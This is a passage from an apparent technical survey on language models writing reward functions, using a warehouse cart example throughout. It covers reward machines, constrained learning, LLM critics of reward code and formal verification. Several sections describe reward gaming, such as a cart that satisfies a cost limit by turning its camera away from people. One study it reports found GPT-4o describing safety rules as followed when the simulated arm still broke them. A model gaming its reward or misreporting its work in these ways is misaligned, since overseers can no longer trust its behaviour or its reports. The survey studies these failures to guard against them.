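Some recent systems do use a model's judgement as the potential. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to estimate from camera images how close the agent is to its next sub-goal. The estimate is used as the potential in training, so errors in it should affect the speed of learning more than the behaviour the agent ends up learning.

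### Reward machines

The next restriction applies to the structure of the whole reward. A reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a finite automaton (a set of states joined by arrows) that tracks progress through a task. An event in the environment moves the machine along an arrow, which gives a reward. Some machines also have an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure, both of which end the episode. A separate piece of code, the labelling function, detects which events are occurring at every step.

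Here is a machine for the cart, with the aisle as a forbidden zone and the payment for each arrow in brackets:

```
FETCHING --box_loaded (0)--> CARRYING --at_bay (+10)--> DELIVERED (end)
   |                            |
   +--------in_aisle (0)--------+---------------------> VIOLATED (end)
```

The agent observes the machine's current state as well as its own surroundings, because the reward depends on history. Arriving at the bay earns 10 with a box on board and nothing without one. If each second still deducts 0.1, the long route earns a total of 8.4. If a cart enters the aisle, its trip ends and its total is only the time penalties so far.

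The choice of event matters more than the penalty. If `contact` replaces `in_aisle` and any collision happens halfway along the aisle, the short route returns 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 0.5, about 8.5, and the cart goes back to the aisle. A rejecting state bans an event only if the agent can be sure of avoiding it without giving up too much reward. For an event that happens by chance, the state acts as one more penalty, which can be too small.

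Designers can also produce the machine from a sentence in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. *LTL and Beyond* (2019), by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, set out this route. "Stay out of the aisle until you reach the bay" becomes

¬aisle U bay

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The compiler works out what remains of the sentence after each step:

- If the cart is at the bay, nothing remains, and the sentence is true.
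- If the cart is in the aisle, nothing that happens later can help, and the sentence is false.
- Otherwise the same sentence remains.

Each possible remainder becomes a state of the machine. The three remainders here are the sentence itself, true and false, which correspond to CARRYING, DELIVERED and VIOLATED. Adding "load the box first" to the sentence gives the fourth state. The designers then attach a reward to the arrow that leads to "true". The number of states can grow very quickly for long sentences, but the translation is mechanical, so a person needs to check only the sentence and the labelling function.

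### Machines written by language models

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the automaton directly, along with labelling functions in Python and a short instruction for each state. The automaton's rewards supplement the environment's own reward, which comes only at the end of the task. On three hard grid-world puzzles with keys and locked doors, only their agent made progress, in a comparison that included a plain agent, one with a curiosity bonus and a language model acting as the agent itself. In a Minecraft-like world, an agent trained with the generated automaton progressed through wood, stone and iron to a diamond. On robot-arm tasks, training with the automaton mostly beat training on the final reward alone. These comparisons show that a generated automaton is much better than a sparse reward, but not whether it is better than a free-form generated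 reward.

Creus Castanver and colleagues list the corrections a person had to make to several of the machines. In one puzzle, GPT-4o's machine did not account for the agent dropping the key after picking it up. In another, the machine gave rewards too rarely, and a person suggested adding them for crossing doors or entering new rooms. On the robot-arm tasks, the machines included the right events but assigned the wrong reward amounts, so the arm learned to grasp the object but left it where it was until someone rescaled the rewards. A machine can therefore still omit an event or give it the wrong weight, but such faults are easier to find because a reader can check its handful of arrows one by one.

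Creus Castanver and colleagues also argue that a generated machine preserves the best policy of the original task if no loop through the machine gives a positive total reward and the final reward exceeds anything the agent can collect without finishing. In the corrected puzzle, for example, picking up the key adds 0.1 and losing it subtracts 0.1, so repeating the two gains nothing. A short program can check the loops of a finite machine, and this check rules out the kind of pacing seen in the Minecraft agent.

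The two conditions do not guarantee that the best route stays the same, though. Suppose a delivery gives a reward of 10 and the discount factor is 0.95, so that the short route returns 6.3 and the long one 4.6. If the machine adds a one-time reward of 5 for passing a gate on the third step of the long route, that route's return rises by about 4.5 to 9.1, making it the best. Both conditions still hold, so the paper's argument, which is only a sketch, needs a stronger condition. The change is safe in this example, but a checkpoint inside the aisle would draw the cart towards the aisle instead, and "entering new rooms" is a checkpoint of this kind.

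The labelling function can also fail. If it looks for "magma" where the game has "lava", even a perfect automaton never leaves its safe states. Creus Castanver and colleagues had open models of several sizes write automata for 1,000 small tasks, and another language model judged the results. Larger models were more reliable, and Mistral-Small was better at producing a valid automaton than at writing correct labelling code.

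RM-VLM replaces the labelling code with a vision-language model, which also makes mistakes. Parac and colleagues therefore keep a probability for each state of the machine and base rewards on the change in the expected total. They also have the language model include physical preconditions. If a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a false report that it is open cannot complete the task. In navigation, robot manipulation and object collection, they report higher success rates than earlier methods that take rewards from vision-language models.

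Rare hazards suit this scheme badly. Suppose the cart hits someone on one step in 200, which is about 5% of ten-step trips. A detector catches 90% of collisions and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other steps. When it reports a collision, the probability that one has happened is

0.005 × 0.9 / (0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.05) ≈ 8%

A penalty of 20 would then reduce the cart's reward by about 1.7 for the report. The calculation is correct, but it weakens the penalty for the events that need a strong one. A contact sensor with few false alarms would avoid the problem.

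### Filling in numbers only

The tightest template is also one of the oldest. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, let GPT-4 choose from a short menu of reward terms and set their values. The work has two stages. In the first, GPT-4 completes a description such as "The torso of the robot should pitch upward at [NUM: 0.0] degrees", replacing each marked gap with a number or with one of the listed choices. In the second, another call to GPT-4 translates the description into calls to ready-made functions, for example `set_torso_rewards(height, pitch)`. The reward always has the form

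R = −(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …)

Each n measures how far some quantity, such as the height of the torso, is from its target. The model sets the targets and the non-negative weights w. A planner then uses this reward to work out the robot's movements as the robot moves, without any training.

Since no term can rise above zero, the reward cannot grow without limit, and the agent cannot collect a bonus by repeating a loop of actions. The language model also cannot reverse a sign, but it can still choose a bad target or a weight so small that the term has no effect. If a hazard is missing from the menu, the model cannot write a term for it, however clearly the user describes it.

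Yu and colleagues tried the system on 17 tasks with a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm and hand. They generated ten responses for each task and ran each one 50 times. The system solved about 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for Code as Policies, in which the model writes a program that controls the robot through a set of ready-made skills. This comparison favours rewards over direct control code, but it does not test fixed terms against free-form reward code. A second baseline kept the menu but omitted the description stage. When asked to open a drawer, it often rewarded the open drawer but not bringing the hand to the handle. The description stage therefore helps prevent omissions, at least those that make the task fail.

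On a real arm, the planner sometimes found fast, dexterous movements that were beyond the hardware. Yu and colleagues therefore added a term that encourages steady motion to the menu, and the programs printed in their paper for the real arm call it. A designer could make such a term compulsory. If the cart's description always contained "Keep at least [NUM: 1.0] metres from people", with a lower limit on the number and a weight that the model could not change, the model could no longer omit the hazard. The designer would have to choose a sufficient weight.

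### A limit outside the reward

Every template so far leaves safety and speed in the same sum, where enough of one can pay for a lack of the other. Constrained reinforcement learning separates them. Alongside the reward R it uses a cost C, which measures harm, and a limit d:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, and J_C(π) is its expected total cost. For the cart, suppose C is 1 for a contact and 0 otherwise, there is no discounting, and the limit d is 0.01. A cart that always takes the short route has an expected cost of 0.05, which exceeds the limit. This would still be true if the reward for a delivery were 10,000 or the penalty for each second were 50, because the reward does not affect whether J_C(π) exceeds d.

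One common training method finds the size of the penalty itself, so a language model or a person doesn't have to guess it. The method subtracts a penalty λ for each contact, raising λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it while the policy stays below. For the cart, λ would settle at 12, the threshold from the earlier calculation. If someone multiplied all the rewards by ten, λ would settle at 120.

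A limit on the average still allows some collisions. A cart that randomly takes the aisle on one trip in five hits someone on 1% of trips, which the limit permits, and its average reward of 8.52 is slightly above the 8.4 for never using the aisle. In *E2CFD*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) distinguish this kind of requirement from two stricter ones, one requiring the expected cost to be zero and the other requiring almost every episode to stay within the limit. A designer would probably want one of the stricter requirements for contact with people.

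The cost function can have the same faults as a reward. If it counts people in the camera's view, the cart can meet the limit by pointing the camera away from them. The method also has to estimate the contact rate from trips the cart has made. If the limit is one contact in 10,000 trips, this takes tens of thousands of trips for each policy it compares. The simulator can also be wrong. If short trips lead to contact 1% of the time in simulation but 5% of the time in the real warehouse, a cart that always takes the aisle would meet a 1% limit in training and exceed it in the warehouse.

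### When the model writes the cost

In E2CFD, a language model writes the cost functions. It receives the task, the safety requirement and the environment's original reward and cost functions, and drafts several candidates. People add some imperfect ones of their own. A filter rejects code with syntax errors, and a human reviewer removes cost functions that plainly contradict the requirement. The system trains a policy briefly with each remaining cost function, scores the results and combines the functions into a weighted sum, which becomes the starting point for the next round.

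Although the safety cost is called separate, Wang and colleagues add it to the reward as a penalty and train on the sum with an ordinary algorithm, so nothing in training enforces a limit. The limit can still influence the score that determines which cost the system keeps. But a language model also writes the scoring function, and a fault in that function would directly affect the selection.

The experiments used one task, in which a simulated robot must cross a plane to a goal and avoid fixed hazardous areas. An ordinary algorithm with no safety measure reached the goal every time and had 0.220 hazard exposures per episode. The table gives the results for E2CFD with two model-written scoring functions and with scoring done early or late in training.

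| Scoring function | When scored | Task completed | Hazard exposures per episode | Training time (ordinary algorithm = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Late | 100% | 0.000 | 1.60 |
| First | Early | 100% | 0.023 | 1.08 |
| Second | Late | 86.7% | 0.013 | 1.79 |
| Second | Early | 100% | 0.039 | 1.11 |

Every version is far safer than the ordinary algorithm. Wang and colleagues also report lower costs than five established methods of constrained training on the standard version of the task, which limits total cost to 10. But only one row of the results would meet a limit of 0.01, and the results varied visibly with the scoring function the model wrote. The hazards were also few, fixed and named in advance. Wang and colleagues say the language model often overlooks requirements because the prompts are incomplete, so they kept the human reviewer.

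It would be better for people to write the cost and the limit, which may take only a few lines, and leave the reward to the model. If people want to state the limits in words, a template can help there too. According to *From Words to Safety* (2025), most work on language and robots has focused on rewards, and only a handful of projects derive explicit safety constraints. The paper's system parses instructions for a moving robot into constraint templates and passes them to a safety filter that works while the robot is running, so the constraints apply regardless of the reward.

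### The price of less freedom

Restricting what the model may write also limits the rewards it can express. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their menu cannot express a reward that changes over time and that someone has to design a new description template for each type of robot. Li and colleagues object that such a system cannot cope with unexpected situations in an open world. The chair-pushing program from Text2Reward, with its staged bonuses and its cut-off at 36 degrees of tilt, could not be written as a plain sum of distances to targets. A reward machine could represent the stages, but it has trouble with matters of degree, because an automaton can use an instruction like "drive smoothly" only after someone turns it into an event with a threshold.

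Restricting what the model may write may only slightly reduce how well agents learn the task. ARCHIE's restricted rewards trained agents more reliably than GPT-4's unrestricted first attempts did. Unrestricted writing seems to help mainly in a system like Eureka, which can generate hundreds of rewards and discard nearly all of them.

The loss could matter more for safety, because a template also keeps the model from using what it knows. When language models could write rewards for a racing game without restrictions, they often included collision avoidance and penalties for leaving the track. If a template's designers forget forklifts, the model can't add a term for them, even if it would have thought of them.

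Separate costs are one way around this problem. People can write the first cost and its limit, and the model can propose more costs, each with its own limit. Adding a limit can only remove policies from the permitted set. A faulty limit may keep the cart parked, but it cannot permit a collision that the first limit forbids.

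## Having a second model review the reward code

A template fixes the form of a reward function, but the language model can still make mistakes in the parts it fills in. A reward critic, usually a second call to a language model, reads the finished code before training and can send it back for changes. The review costs little. Su and colleagues estimate that a GPT-4 call costs 1 to 10 cents and takes 1 to 10 seconds. At that price, reviewing each of the 400 programs that Eureka may write for a task would cost between $4 and $40.

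### The review loop

Li and colleagues printed the full prompts of *Auto MC-Reward*, the Minecraft system, so it is possible to follow their critic in detail. GPT-4 both designs the reward and reviews it, in separate calls. As the critic, it receives the task description, the list of inputs that the reward may use, facts about the game such as the names of blocks, and the rules for the reward's format. It also receives the code, with comments in which the designer has explained its plan. The review goes like this:

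1. The critic checks whether the code follows the format rules, whether it does what its comments say, and whether it fits the facts about the game.
2. It returns its reasoning, a verdict of true or false and, if the code fails, a critique.
3. After a failure, the designer receives the reasoning and the critique, and either edits the program or writes a new one.
4. The critic reviews the new version. It does at most three reviews.

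In the paper's pseudocode, if the program also fails its third review, the designer revises it once more and that version goes into training without a review. This does little harm in a game, but for a machine that works near people, a third failure should stop the loop until a person has looked at the code.

Comparing code with its comments can expose some dangerous faults. In Eureka, the penalty for spinning an object too fast shrank as the speed rose, which contradicted GPT-4's explanation of it. A critic could have found the conflict by calculating the penalty at two speeds. But the comparison does not help if the plan leaves out a hazard, because the code then matches the plan. The critic's prompt also exempts it from checking whether the reward function meets the task description. This is odd, since the paper lists misunderstanding of the task among the errors that the critic should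 remove.

A worked example in the paper's appendix shows the critic's first review of a reward for finding diamonds. The critic found that the draft would crash at the first step, because it compared the agent's health with a value saved at the previous step and no value had been saved yet. The designer was told to fix this. The critic missed two other mistakes. The draft swapped the fixed weights for final outcomes and intermediate signals, so one step towards a diamond would earn 1 and reaching it would add only 0.1. The draft also required the agent to come within one metre of the diamond, while the task description said two. The swapped weights may be a slip in the printed example, because the finished programs in the paper have them in the right order. The critic was not required to check the distance against the task description.

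### What the critic added in Minecraft

Li and colleagues trained agents to search for diamonds with and without the critic. They also trained agents with and without the trajectory analyser, the separate GPT-4 call that reads records of failed runs. The first row of the table shows the imitation-trained agent before this training.

| Version | Found a diamond | Died | Escaped lava |
|---|---|---|---|
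| Starting agent | 38.9% | 55.6% | 46.8% |
| Designer alone | 35.1% | 58.2% | 30.4% |
| Designer and critic | 40.5% | 49.3% | 40.7% |
| Designer and analyser | 43.1% | 47.8% | 64.8% |
| Designer, critic and analyser | 45.2% | 45.2% | 70.0% |

Training on unreviewed rewards made the agent worse than the starting agent on all three measures. When the critic reviewed the rewards, the trained agent found more diamonds and died less often than the starting agent, but it still escaped lava less often. Neither the task description nor the designer's first plan mentioned lava, so the critic had little basis for flagging a missing lava penalty. The analyser received the last 32 steps of ten failed runs, which clearly showed the cause of death.

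When the analyser was already in use, adding the critic raised the success rate by 2.1 percentage points and cut deaths by 2.6 points. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the critic catching errors the designer makes when turning the analyser's advice into code, such as writing "magma" for "lava". The critic can catch this one because its prompt lists "lava" among the block names. The table gives a single figure for each version and no spread over repeated training runs, so some of the 2.1-point difference may be due to chance. The larger gain from the analyser is consistent with the lava episodes, in which the agent's behaviour revealed each fault.

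### One requirement at a time

A critic that reviews a whole reward function has to check for several aims at once. Xie, Xu and colleagues divided this work in ERFSL, their system for simulated data-collecting vehicles. The vehicles had to avoid collisions, stay inside a boundary, reach sensors before their data overflowed and save energy. GPT-4o wrote a piece of reward code for each requirement, and the system tested each piece separately. A language model then read the training log and answered yes or no on whether the piece met its requirement.

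The critic in ERFSL corrects the code itself. It lists possible reasons for the failure, rereads the environment code and the requirement, and writes a new version. Xie, Xu and colleagues report that one correction per requirement was enough, even with the smaller model GPT-4o mini. If the environment has no variable that can express a requirement, the model may invent one and ask the user to supply it. The model can therefore ask for a variable to cover a hazard that no input records, whereas Eureka would have to leave that hazard out.

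To test the critic, Xie, Xu and colleagues turned the collision penalty into a reward by replacing a minus sign with a plus sign. The critic found the error. The researchers also gave the faulty reward function to a Eureka-style prompt of their own, which handles the whole function and its numerical results together. With that prompt, the model only adjusted the weights, even after they told it that the code contained errors. Changing the size of the weight changes how strongly the function rewards collisions, but doesn't turn the reward back into a penalty.

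The test used a single planted fault, so a critic that caught only half of such reversals would pass it half the time. The two prompts also differed in several ways, so we cannot tell whether the critic succeeded because it saw one requirement at a time or because it had step-by-step instructions for finding errors. Xie, Xu and colleagues do not report how often the critic "corrects" code that was already right, which matters when the critic can rewrite a penalty by itself.

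### What the code does not show

A reversed sign is visible in the code, but other faults in the warehouse cart's reward are harder to find. The table lists the information a critic would need to find each one.

| Fault in the cart's reward | What the critic needs to know |
|---|---|
| Contact adds 5 instead of subtracting 5 | What the reward is for |
| A hazard has the wrong name | The names that the simulator uses |
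| No term mentions people | That people work in the aisle |
| Rolling back and forth pays more than delivering | How long an episode lasts |
| The penalty applies only when a person is in the camera's view | That the cart can turn its camera away |
| The contact penalty is 5 and has to exceed 12 | How much time the aisle saves, and how often the trained cart will hit someone |

Catching the last fault requires the probability of contact, which nobody has before training. Given the true rate of 5%, a critic could calculate the threshold of 12 and reject a penalty of 5. If an engineer guesses 10% instead, the calculated threshold is 0.6 / 0.10 = 6, and the critic approves a penalty of 8. At the true rate, the short route then returns 9 − 0.4 = 8.6, still more than the long route's 8.4, so the cart drives through the aisle.

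A critic could still run Knox and colleagues' test, which does not need the accident rate. A person could judge a report that "this reward accepts a collision on up to 12% of trips" more easily than a penalty of 5, which means little by itself. The critics in *Auto MC-Reward* and ERFSL do not run this test.

ERFSL sets the sizes of the terms in a separate search. It trains with several sets of weights, summarises the results in words and has GPT-4o raise or lower each weight until the policy meets the requirements. In one test, Xie, Xu and colleagues made the weight on energy use 500 times too large, and GPT-4o needed 5.2 rounds on average to recover. A search like this could also reveal that a contact penalty of 5 is too small, if the log counts collisions and they happen often enough in training to show up.

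### Critics that read the robot's movements

Kim, White and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCritics*, built critics that examine what a robot does instead of the code behind it. Their setting has no reward function and no training. GPT-4o writes a program that controls a robot arm directly, a simulator runs it, and five critics read the record of the arm's movements. These critics are ordinary programs that encode rules from robotics experts:

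- The collision critic measures the distance between the gripper and nearby objects.
- The joint-speed critic compares the arm's speed with a recommended and a maximum value.
- The pinch-point critic looks for parts of the arm that come close enough together to trap a hand.
- The pose critic looks for fast gripper movements in the direction its fingers point, which could spear someone.
- The space critic checks how much of the workspace the arm sweeps through.

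Each check returns an error, a warning or an OK, along with an explanation and a hint. The user can press a button to send the message to GPT-4o, which then revises the program.

Kim, White and colleagues compared this with putting the same rules into GPT-4o's prompt and telling it to review its own program. On three tasks, the programs written with the rules in the prompt averaged 6.3 out of 10, and those revised after feedback from the movement critics averaged 7.7. With the rules in the prompt, GPT-4o usually declared its program finished after two or three attempts. It often described how it had followed a rule, for instance by reducing the speed, although the simulated arm still broke that rule. The movement critics kept finding problems through all five permitted attempts. Neither method got rid of the pinch points.

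The comparison is somewhat biased towards the movement critics, because they also calculated the score and the programs they helped to revise went through more attempts. The scores were equal on one of the three tasks. In a further study, 18 people programmed the arm, some with the critics and some without. The group with critics scored significantly higher on the two easier tasks (6.78 against 5.56 and 6.67 against 5.44), but the difference on the hardest task was not statistically significant. The critics again supplied the score, and Kim, White and colleagues did not have robotics experts check the critics' verdicts.

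The study still shows a weakness in self-review, since GPT-4o had all the rules and could not tell from its code that the arm would break them. A reward function determines movements even less directly, because a policy must first be trained on it. A critic that reviews movements can therefore check a generated reward only after that training. For the cart, such a critic would count contacts with people over many simulated trips, which is the number missing from the last row of the table.

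### Shared blind spots

A program that measures distances is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the language model that wrote the code. A second language model may well do so. Suppose the designer forgets people in 10% of its drafts and the critic overlooks 20% of such omissions. Then 2% of the drafts go into training with the fault:

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

The critic's 20% miss rate has to be measured on drafts that this designer gets wrong, because a rate measured on errors from another source would not show whether the two models tend to forget the same hazards. If they do, the critic might miss 70% of the designer's omissions, and 7% of the drafts would go into training with the fault.

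*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistake, using two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The first covers 71 models and about 14,000 questions, and the second covers 349 models and about 12,000 questions. When two models were both wrong on a question from the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the second leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

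Using a critic from another developer may help less than expected. On the first leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer only about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, and the most accurate models had the most similar errors. A more capable critic makes fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes are more likely to match the designer's.

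Two papers from 2026 report similar results for numerical answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities and found an error correlation of 0.83 between models. Extreme quantities inflate that figure, and more robust methods put it between 0.60 and 0.69. Errors were not noticeably more alike among models from the same family.

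None of these experiments involved reward code, and reviewing a program differs from answering a question. When they studied model judges, Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking another's, so any shared error counted as correct. A reward critic with a checklist and the environment code might notice a fault that it would have made if it had written the code. Still, the results give good reason not to treat a second model's approval as an independent check, especially in *Auto MC-Reward*, where GPT-4 reviews its own work.

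Using a critic from a different developer also doesn't supply information missing from the shared task description, such as the presence of people in the aisle. It would probably help more to give the critic information the designer did not have, such as a list of past accidents in the warehouse or records of how earlier policies behaved.

### When a critic makes the search worse

A critic can also waste the search's limited training runs. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Critic Can Hurt*, using automated machine learning, where a program searches for the best way to make predictions from a table of data. For each dataset, they scored 96 complete methods in advance and let a search try eight of them. In each round, a language model commented on the scores so far and chose the next method to try. At the end, the search returned the best method it had tried.

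They ran the search with the critic, with two separate sets of random choices, and with an oracle that always picked the untried method with the best validation score. They measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect predictions. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, as the critic, the search did worse than random choice on seven of eight datasets. The typical loss was about 0.03, and in the worst case AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Even the oracle beat random choice by less than 0.01, so there was little to gain from using a critic.

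Better models did less damage, but larger models did not always do so. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within 0.006 of random choice on six datasets, while Llama-3.3-70B fell below it on five of them, by up to 0.031. When Du and colleagues gave the small critic 250 methods and 20 rounds on three datasets, its losses nearly disappeared.

Bad advice does limited harm in such a search because the search keeps its best result. A random mistake costs one round, just as a poor random choice would. The serious losses come from a critic that keeps steering towards the wrong methods. Du and colleagues describe this with a simple model. In a fraction q of rounds, the critic is competent and its choice is as good as the best of m random ones. In a fraction β, its advice wastes the round. In the rest, its choice is no better than random. On average, one round is then worth

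qm + (1 − q − β) = 1 + q(m − 1) − β

random tries. The critic can help only if this is more than 1, which means that

q(m − 1) > β

A critic that is competent in 20% of rounds, with m = 3, and wastes 30% of rounds meets the condition, because 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4 is more than 0.3. Eight rounds with this critic are worth 8.8 random tries. If it were competent in only 10% of rounds, eight rounds would be worth 7.2 random tries, and the search would do better without it. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Du and colleagues give an example of a critic that meets it and still does worse than random choice. They also could not measure q, m and β for real critics.

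These numbers do not apply to reward design. All 96 methods in the experiment worked, so random choice did fairly well, whereas a random piece of reward code would rarely train anything useful. The language model also chose the next candidate in the same call as it commented on the scores, so the losses come from the whole selection process, not just the criticism. That process is more like Eureka's reflection step or the Minecraft analyser than a review of code before training. A designer can still make the same comparison by running the loop with and without the critic for the same number of training runs. Li and colleagues did this in Minecraft and found that the critic helped.

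The finding that random mistakes do little harm depends on a score that measures everything the designer cares about. If a critic mistakenly advised lowering the cart's contact penalty from 20 to 5, the cart would make more deliveries, and a search that ranks candidates only by deliveries would keep the change.

In Du and colleagues' simplest remedy, the search ignores the critic in the next round and chooses at random whenever the critic's latest suggestion fails to improve on the best result so far. Over six datasets, this turned an average loss of 0.0054 into a gain of 0.0005. In a reward search, the rule would have the same limitation, because it would stop advice that lowers the task score but let through advice that makes the cart faster and more dangerous.

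### How often critics miss an unsafe reward

Su and colleagues name CARD, which uses a language model as a judge, as one example for reward critics to follow, but add that safety-critical uses will need stronger guarantees. No one seems to have published a figure for how often reward critics miss unsafe rewards. The Minecraft experiment measured the critic's effect on the finished agent, and the ERFSL test covered one fault, a planted sign error.

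An engineer could measure a critic's miss and false-alarm rates by testing it on a mix of correct programs and programs with planted faults of every kind listed in the cart's table. If the critic finds all n planted faults, the usual 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n, so it would have to find all of about 300 faults to support a claim that it misses fewer than 1%.

Planted faults may also be too easy to find. If a person reverses a sign, the critic may catch the error for the same reason the designer model might never have made it. To detect blind spots the two models share, the test would have to include dangerous rewards that the designer wrote itself. Someone would first have to identify those rewards without relying on a similar model, for instance by training policies on them and counting the accidents.

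## Proving properties of the reward and of the trained policy

A critic that finds 300 planted faults in a row may still miss the next one. Formal verification offers stronger assurance because it proves mathematically, usually by machine, that a program or model meets a specification for every possible input. Su and colleagues suggest that a formal verifier could review reward code in place of a second language model, but they do not say what it should prove.

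A verifier could examine the reward code, the behaviour that earns the most reward under that code, or the policy that training produces. A proof about one of these does not carry over to the others. Even if every term in the code has the correct sign, unwanted behaviour can still earn the most reward, and training can fail to find the highest-reward behaviour.

| Object of the proof | What the verifier needs | Does it expose the cart's contact penalty of 5? |
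|---|---|---|
| Reward code | The code and a property | Only if the property states how large the penalty must be |
| Best behaviour under the reward | The reward and a model of the warehouse, with probabilities | Yes |
| Trained policy | The policy and the same model | Yes, if the policy uses the aisle |

### Searching the code for a counterexample

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that checks whether any values of some variables satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. To prove a property of a reward function, an engineer translates the code into such conditions, adds the condition that the property is false, and runs the solver. Any values the solver finds are a counterexample, and if it proves that none exist, the property holds for every input.

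Take the cart's reward with the reversed sign, and count `at_bay` and `contact` as 1 when they are true and 0 when they are false:

R = −0.1 + 10 × at_bay + 5 × contact

The property is that contact always lowers the reward when everything else stays the same. The solver searches for a counterexample, which is a value of `at_bay` for which the reward with contact is at least as high as the reward without it. It finds one away from the bay, where contact raises the reward from −0.1 to 4.9. With the sign corrected, contact lowers the reward from −0.1 to −5.1 away from the bay and from 9.9 to 4.9 at the bay. No counterexample remains, which proves the property.

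A person could check both cases by hand, but most reward functions also depend on speeds and distances, which can take infinitely many values. The solver treats each comparison in the code, such as `nearest_person < 0.3`, as either true or false. It assigns one of the two to every comparison, and a separate routine checks whether any numbers satisfy that assignment. If none do, the solver records the conflict and rules out every other assignment that contains it. The search ends when the solver finds an assignment that some numbers satisfy or has none left to try.

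Several of the faults described earlier break a property that an engineer could state in one line:

| Property | Fault that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Every reward is between −20 and 10 | An exponential term that outweighs all the others |
| Contact always lowers the reward | A reversed sign |
| A faster spin never costs less than a slower one | Eureka's penalty, which was 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and 0.007 at 5.5 |
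| Rolling forward and back never gains reward | The cart's shaping reward, which gains 0.3 per round trip |
| The code reads only variables on an approved list | A penalty that depends on the camera's view |

A short program can check the last property without a solver by listing the variables that the code reads. The list would not include `person_in_camera_view`.

A contact penalty of 5 passes the sign check, but so would a penalty of 0.01. The engineer could require contact to lower the reward by at least 12, but would then have to know that minimum, which depends on how often the cart hits people.

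Solvers handle sums, comparisons and branches well, but exponentials are harder and may make a solver return "unknown". If the code calls a physics engine, the engineer has to replace the call with a simpler description, and the proof then covers only the simplified version. Property-based testing is an easier alternative that runs the real code on thousands of random inputs and checks the property on each. Almost any two speeds above 5 would expose the faulty spin penalty. Random inputs would probably miss a fault that occurs at one value in a billion, whereas a solver can work out that value from the code.

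### A penalty that no later gain can repay

How large must the contact penalty be so that hitting someone never pays, whatever the layout of the warehouse? An answer needs only the discount factor and the range of the other rewards, which a solver can supply. Suppose that every reward apart from the contact penalty c lies between r_min and r_max. The best that can follow a contact is the highest reward at every step from now on:

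r_max + γr_max + γ²r_max + … − c = r_max/(1 − γ) − c

If the cart avoids the contact and can go on avoiding contacts, the worst it can get is r_min/(1 − γ). Contact is therefore never worthwhile if

c > (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

The cart's other rewards range from −0.1 to 9.9, so the bound is 10/0.05 = 200 with a discount factor of 0.95 and 1,000 with a factor of 0.99. The bound is conservative because it allows for a cart that delivers a box every second.

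The derivation assumes that the contact is certain. If an action leads to contact only with probability p, the agent pays p × c on average, and the condition becomes

c > (r_max − r_min)/(p(1 − γ))

A penalty of 201 satisfies the original condition at a discount factor of 0.95. But for an action with a 5% risk, it lowers the agent's expected return by only about 10, while the action could bring in up to 200 more than the safe one. The lower bound on the penalty rises as the risk falls, from 4,000 for a 5% risk to 2 million for a risk of one in ten thousand, and no finite penalty is large enough for every level of risk.

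Delay raises the requirement too. A car that is going too fast to stop will crash, but it goes on earning rewards until it does, and discounting shrinks the penalty in the meantime. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, consider an agent that pays a cost C at every step after a crash, forever. In a world without chance events, they prove that the best policy never takes an unsafe action if

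C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where H is the longest possible delay between the point of no return and the crash. With a discount factor of 0.95, dividing by γᴴ multiplies the first term by 1.7 for a delay of 10 steps and by about 170 for a delay of 100. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) derives a threshold with the same exponential growth and warns that the penalty can become extremely large if the agent is short-sighted.

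Thomas and colleagues also sketch a version for chance events, in which a risky action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q, and a safe action leads to one with probability below p. One of the conditions on C has qγᴴ − p as its denominator, so the required cost grows without limit as qγᴴ falls toward p. The formula works only if qγᴴ is greater than p, but they say in the same appendix that q cannot exceed p, so no cost satisfies the condition as written. The idea could still work where the risks clearly differ, as they do for the cart's two routes.

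A penalty can also be too small in a deterministic environment. In an example from *ROSARL* (2023), the best policy goes to an unsafe state because that stops the negative reward for each further step, just as walking into lava could earn a higher total reward in Minecraft. The bound for contact that is certain to happen covers this case because it compares contact with the worst safe future.

All of these results concern the best policy, but common training algorithms optimize a slightly different objective. Many add a bonus for keeping the agent's actions partly random, which helps it explore. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that with such a bonus, a large enough penalty makes the best policy safe only to within a margin δ, which the designer can make as small as desired but not zero.

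Thomas and colleagues trained four simulated robots with the penalty calculated from their bound. They report far fewer safety violations than with several established methods, at comparable performance. The theorem does not strictly apply to these agents, because it relies on the most pessimistic of several predictions about what will happen next. The practical algorithm averages the predictions instead, since the pessimistic version worked less well.

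### Checking which behaviour the reward favours

The bound has to be cautious because it ignores what can happen in the warehouse. Probabilistic model checking makes use of that information. An engineer describes the environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions available in each state and the probability of every outcome. In PRISM, a language for such models, the cart's choice takes a few lines:

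```
mdp
module cart
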